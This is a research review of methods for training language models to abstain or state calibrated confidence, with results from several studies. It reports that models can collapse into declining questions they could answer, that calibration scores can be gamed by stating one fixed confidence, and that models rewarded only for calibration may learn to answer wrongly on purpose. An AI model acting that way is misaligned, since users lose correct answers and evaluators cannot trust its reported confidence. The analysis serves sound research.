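Models rarely act on a penalty for wrong answers when it is only stated in the prompt, so researchers have tried training them to do so. Some penalise wrong answers more than abstentions during training, and others reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. Another approach needs less compute because it leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate rule to decide which answers to show. Each approach has reduced errors or overconfidence on questions like those used to develop it, but the gains often shrink, and sometimes disappear, on different kinds of questions or with new wording.

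### Rewarding "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards usually gives a model 1 point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. Reinforced Hesitation, a method from Mohamadi and colleagues, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-L$ for a wrong answer. The prompt allows the model to abstain. In each round the model attempts a batch of problems, a program scores its final answers, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring responses more likely.

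They first tried this on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 puzzles with penalties from 0 to 20. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. These copies abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones. The copy trained with a penalty of 20 stopped answering altogether.

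The effect was weaker on competition problems from the MATH benchmark, for which they used Qwen3.5-4B. The table shows three of the five penalties, and some of the figures can be calculated from the others.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | about 93% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

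The penalty of 1 reduced right answers by one and errors by five per 100 problems, which almost any user would accept. Raising the penalty to 10 reduced right answers by another 25 and errors by only 3.5 more. The increase is worthwhile only if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Mohamadi and colleagues report the same trade-off on medical exam questions, including a set that the models had not trained on.

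### How a penalty can train a model to answer nothing

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can stop answering even questions it would almost always get right.

Suppose a model answers a question with probability $g$, and its answer has probability $p$ of being right. An internal score $v$ determines $g$: the higher the score, the more likely the model is to answer. Developers often add an "anchor" to the training, a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model, whose score was $v_0$. If the questions could be trained independently, each step would change $v$ in proportion to

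$$g(1-g)\,\bigl[\,p(1+L)-L-\beta\,(v-v_0)\,\bigr]$$

The first part of the bracket is the expected score for answering, and the last part is the anchor's pull towards the original model. The factor outside, $g(1-g)$, multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore gets almost no signal that answering would raise its score, and the anchor's pull is also about 250 times weaker than when the model answers half the time.

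This alone would not stop a model from answering easy questions, because there the expected score for answering is positive and pushes $v$ up. But a model uses many of the same parameters for every question. If answering everything would lose points on average, training on the hard questions can make the model less likely to answer any of them. Meanwhile, the average training score rises towards zero, the score for never answering, so a developer who watches only that score will see steady improvement.

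Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They measured the model on 500 separate questions that it could answer well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When they forced it to answer, it still got 94–97% right. In a control run, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. All three repetitions gave the same result.

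A single run with a 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps. The model then gave no answers for about 6,000 steps before it started answering again, and by the end its median probability of answering was back at 1.0 (the mean was 0.65). So the collapse isn't always permanent, but few developers would wait that long with no reason to expect a recovery.

A common training algorithm can also change the penalty. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Take a group of eight in which seven responses abstain and one answers. If the answer earns $r$, the average is $r/8$ and the standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt7/8$, so the answer's adjusted reward is

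$$\frac{r-r/8}{|r|\sqrt7/8}=\pm\sqrt7\approx\pm2.65$$

The size of $r$ has cancelled out, so a wrong answer counts exactly as much as a right one, whether the developer set the penalty at 1 or 100. The model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold should have been 82%.

Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so this problem doesn't apply to their results, but the collapse does seem to fit them. Without a penalty, their puzzle model got about 84% right, so answering everything would lose points on average at penalties of 10 and 20 but not at 1 or 2. At 20, the model never recovered. At 10, it was abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles by around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. On MATH, answering everything would also have lost slightly at a penalty of 10, but that model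 kept answering most problems. An average loss therefore makes collapse possible but not certain. Che and colleagues built their training mixture to produce such a loss, so their experiments don't show how often developers would cause collapse by accident.

### Can one model learn every threshold?

Reinforced Hesitation needs a separate model for each penalty, which is impractical for a chatbot whose users differ in how serious an error is for them. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH, choosing the penalty at random for each problem and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 for the separate models. A model trained at one fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the random ones, did slightly better.

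Researchers at ByteDance had even less success in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems using Kalai and colleagues' wording, with a random threshold between 0 and 1 in each prompt. The model learned to abstain more in general, but not to adjust to the threshold. It still often abstained at a threshold of 0, where it should always guess. The researchers used GRPO, which may have erased some of the differences between penalties. That can't be the full explanation, because Mohamadi and colleagues' model also responded only weakly, even though its training didn't have this flaw.

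Moon trained models with examples instead of rewards. He measured P(True) for OLMo 3 7B's answers to 2,276 TriviaQA questions and recalibrated those probabilities. He then fine-tuned three copies of the model to answer only when the recalibrated probability was above the threshold in the prompt, and to say "I don't know" otherwise. He trained these copies with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and later trained another copy with four thresholds. The table gives the share of test questions that the models answered.

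| Threshold in the prompt | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.5 and 0.9 | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Trained at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 64% | 27% | 5% |

The first row shows a clear failure, because the model answered fewer questions at 0.3, the most lenient threshold, than at 0.5. At 0.75 it did no better than if it had never answered. This may be partly because only 3.3% of the training questions called for an answer at 0.9, so training did little to teach the model more than to decline when it saw the threshold wording.

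Training at four thresholds put the coverage in the right order, and the model scored above the always-abstain baseline at two thresholds it had not seen, 0.4 and 0.6. But it still failed a test that Moon had set in advance, because at every new threshold its choices matched the recalibrated P(True) rule for a neighbouring threshold at least as well as the rule for the correct one. This was also a single run with 50% more training examples, so the improvement may not come from the extra thresholds alone.

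Then Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before each question, leaving the questions and scoring unchanged. At a threshold of 0.75, coverage rose from 1% to 93–94% in the first set of models and to 93% in the model trained at four thresholds. This harmless request for brevity overrode most of what the models had learned about when to decline. A user could easily make the same request, and a benchmark that always uses the same prompt would not reveal the problem.

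Neither result shows that training can't work. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two-threshold method raised the score at 0.75 from −0.054 to +0.088 points per question, although Moon ran this only once, on 500 questions.

### Training the confidence instead

The difficulties above come from asking a model to decide whether to answer. An alternative is to have it answer every question and state its confidence, so that the threshold can be applied afterwards. The same model then works with any threshold, and it never stops answering during training.

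Damani and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of its own uncertainty, and then gives its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty for that number. This combination makes honest confidence the best strategy even when the model chooses its own answer.

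The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which normally require facts from two of the paragraphs supplied with each question. To create uncertainty, they removed one of these two paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other benchmarks, covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

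| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, six other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model judging its answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

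The ordinary reward made the model much more accurate on HotpotQA, but its stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The model trained with RLCR was about one point less accurate, but its confidence was informative. On the other six benchmarks, RLCR was better than the alternatives on all three measures, though its average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still large.

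The written analysis accounts for only a small part of the gain. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip it, calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the ordinary model lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Skipping the analysis also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113, which may justify the higher error for a busy service.

Results on maths were more mixed. RLCR nearly matched the ordinary reward on accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. On other subjects, it lowered the error from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy also fell from 52.5% to 50.9%. A version that first learned from 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis had the lowest calibration error on other subjects, at 0.18, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, four points lower than before any training.

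After their attempt to state the threshold failed, the ByteDance researchers averaged over all thresholds and arrived at the same reward. To test the model, they compared the ratio of right to wrong answers among those shown, averaged over every threshold, with the ratio when the model answered everything. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard maths problems, their 4-billion-parameter model had a log gain of 0.806, against 0.207 for GPT-5. With natural logarithms, the ratio rose by a factor of about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. A model that gives every answer the same confidence gains nothing on this measure, so the result is evidence of discrimination. But the small model had been trained on maths problems with this reward, and GPT-5 presumably had not.

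They also found a way to estimate confidence without having the model write it out. Some reinforcement learning methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a response will get. If the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, this prediction estimates the probability that the answer is right. The researchers describe it as a strong baseline.

Che and colleagues recommend this general approach for collapse, with one change, which is that a right answer should earn more than 1 point relative to the Brier penalty. With 1 point, an honest model's expected reward is $p^2$, which is almost flat near zero, so a model that nearly always fails a question gains very little reward from a small improvement. They used 2 points, and on the mixture of questions that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from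 43% to 69%. However, they used a small trained component to read the confidence from the model's internal state instead of asking the model to write it, so their result doesn't directly apply to a chatbot.

Mohamadi and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they compared the two approaches on MATH. A model trained in the style of RLCR, with a threshold applied to its stated confidence, did as well as Reinforced Hesitation when errors carried no penalty. With a penalty, the Reinforced Hesitation models, which were trained for particular penalties, scored higher, especially when the penalty was high. Training for a particular penalty may therefore work better if the developer knows how heavily to penalise errors and the model already solves most of the training problems. Otherwise, training the model's stated confidence looks safer.

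### Leaving the model alone

A developer can apply a threshold without retraining the model that writes the answers. Moon's external rule shows an answer only if its P(True), converted into a probability of being right, is above the threshold. With 2,540 labelled TriviaQA questions used for the conversion, OLMo 3 scored 0.112 points per question at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.036 at 0.75. Both scores were higher than the same model's scores after abstention training. At a threshold of 0.9, the external rule's score fell slightly below zero.

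Labelled questions make a large difference to the score. Without conversion, the score at 0.75 was −0.887. Conversion with 100 labelled questions raised it to −0.042, and with 200 to +0.023, which is most of the improvement gained from using all 2,540.

Terven and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-14B to predict whether the original model's answers were right. The training data were 8,000 examples, made up of the original model's four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. They calibrated the copy's predictions on 500 more questions and tested it at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Compared with the original model's calibrated P(True), the fine-tuned copy raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. Out of every 100 questions, that is about 26 right answers instead of 16, with four or five errors in both cases.

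They also used reinforcement learning to train twelve copies of the model itself to answer or abstain, but could not establish a consistent gain. The comparison with the judge was uneven, because the reinforcement learning used 504 questions and the judge used all 2,000.

Other researchers want a guarantee as well as a good average. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, adapt conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a sample of past cases into a bound on future ones. Their procedure is:

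1. Have the model answer $n$ questions with known answers, and give each answer an uncertainty score, for example from its token probabilities.
2. Choose the share of questions the model should answer, $1-\alpha$.
3. Set the cutoff so that about this share of the scores falls below it.
4. Answer a new question if its score is below the cutoff, and otherwise say "I don't know".

The model will then answer at least a share $1-\alpha$ of new questions on average. If $c$ of the $n$ answers were right and the cutoff keeps at least a share $1-\beta$ of the right ones, Xu and colleagues bound the accuracy of the answers shown from below by

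$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}}\cdot\frac{c}{n}$$

Suppose the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, the developer has it answer only half of them, and that half contains 480 of the right answers. The bound is about 96%, almost the same as the 480 out of 500 the developer could have counted directly. The proof also treats $c/n$, the accuracy on this sample, as the model's true accuracy. The two are equal only on average over many samples, so the bound on accuracy is weaker than a strict guarantee.

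Xu and colleagues try to improve the uncertainty score by measuring how strongly the layers thought to store facts change the model's internal representation of the question. With their method, an average of 75.0% of the answers shown were right across six datasets, the highest share among the methods they compared. If a right answer earned 1 point and an error lost 3, that accuracy would score zero on average, the same as never answering.

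All of these methods need new questions to resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In conformal prediction this assumption is called exchangeability, and a change of subject breaks it. Terven and colleagues' judge improved on P(True) on NQ-Open too, but still scored lower than it would have by never answering. Moon's conversion also scored lower than never answering when he moved it from TriviaQA to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75. When he moved it from PopQA to TriviaQA, it was overcautious but still useful at a threshold of 0.5. A developer who can't find labelled questions like those users will ask would therefore do better to calibrate on harder questions than on easier ones.

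### Is a calibration score still informative after training on it?

Training a model with a Brier reward directly optimises the score that many calibration tests report. The score should improve, but part of the improvement can come from a change that isn't useful to anyone.

Moon saw an extreme case when he trained OLMo 3 to state its recalibrated P(True) in words. Two of the three copies gave 29% for about 99% of their answers. Their Brier scores were much better than the original model's, because the original had stated near-certainty for almost every answer, but the new confidence was almost no help in deciding which answers to trust. The same training on Qwen2.5-7B produced 14 different values and a positive score at a threshold of 0.75, so the method doesn't always fail like this.

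RLCR's results show some of the same effect. On HotpotQA, the model trained only for right answers was wrong 37% of the time. Its Brier score and ECE were also 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, as they would be if it claimed 100% confidence every time. RLCR lowered the Brier score to 0.21, but a model with the same accuracy as RLCR's would score 0.24 by claiming 62% for every answer, which is most of the improvement. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model also learned to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones more often than chance. On HotpotQA it may have done this partly by noticing when a paragraph was missing, which is useful but different from knowing what it remembers.

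An evaluator should therefore compare a trained model with a baseline that always reports the model's average accuracy as its confidence. This check matters most for ByteDance's claim that its small model matched Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on calibration error for SimpleQA. The small model was far less accurate, so it could have achieved a low calibration error by always reporting low confidence.

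Damani and colleagues used another test, which is harder to pass by always reporting the same confidence. They asked a model the same question many times and added up its average confidence in each different answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. On HotpotQA, RLCR's totals clustered close to 100%. On other subjects, the totals often exceeded 100%, although less so than the ordinary model's. The test needs no answer key, so a developer can run it on real users' questions.

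Once a model has been trained for calibration, its calibration score on ordinary questions can't show whether it has learned about its own knowledge or only about question difficulty. Moon's abstention training on OLMo 3 seems to have taught the model only about difficulty, which such a score would not have revealed. A developer who wants to claim that a model has self-knowledge should therefore hold out for testing some questions on which similar models disagree.

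Accuracy needs a separate check, with abstention switched off, because Damani and colleagues warn that larger models may learn to give wrong answers deliberately if the reward covers only calibration. The held-out set should also include Moon's brevity test and other ordinary rewordings. The brevity test is the easiest of these tests to run, and Moon's trained models failed it completely.

### What abstention costs the user

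The always-abstain baseline scores zero, but a person who gets no answer still has a problem to solve. Even with Terven and colleagues' improved judge, the system declined about 69% of the trivia questions. The MATH model trained with a penalty of 10 withheld about a quarter of the answers it could otherwise have got right.

Asking the model again can recover answers that it first declined to give. Mohamadi and colleagues put each puzzle to the model trained with a penalty of 1 up to 64 times, stopping at the first answer. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. About four in five of the recovered answers were right, so the model had been declining many puzzles that it could solve on another attempt. Nearly all the rest were errors that the first "I don't know" had prevented, so a user who keeps asking will also get more wrong answers.

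When a model abstained, they also passed the problem to another model trained with a lower penalty. On MATH, this gave 90.0% right answers with an average of 1.58 calls per problem, close to the 91.1% from a majority vote over 16 attempts. The last model in the chain was always willing to guess, so wrong answers rose to about 10%, nearly as many as without any abstention training. Stopping one model earlier kept wrong answers below 7% and left 4.6% of the problems unanswered.

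A model that states its confidence doesn't have to withhold doubtful answers, but readers must decide which ones to trust. RLCR's model still got 38% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, slightly more than the model trained only for right answers. The stated confidence doesn't help readers who ignore it, and a low calibration error doesn't show that people will read "60%" as a warning. In the ByteDance tests, the small model had a log gain of 0.183 when it flagged doubtful claims, far below its 0.806 when it withheld whole answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain from flagging claims was 0.019.
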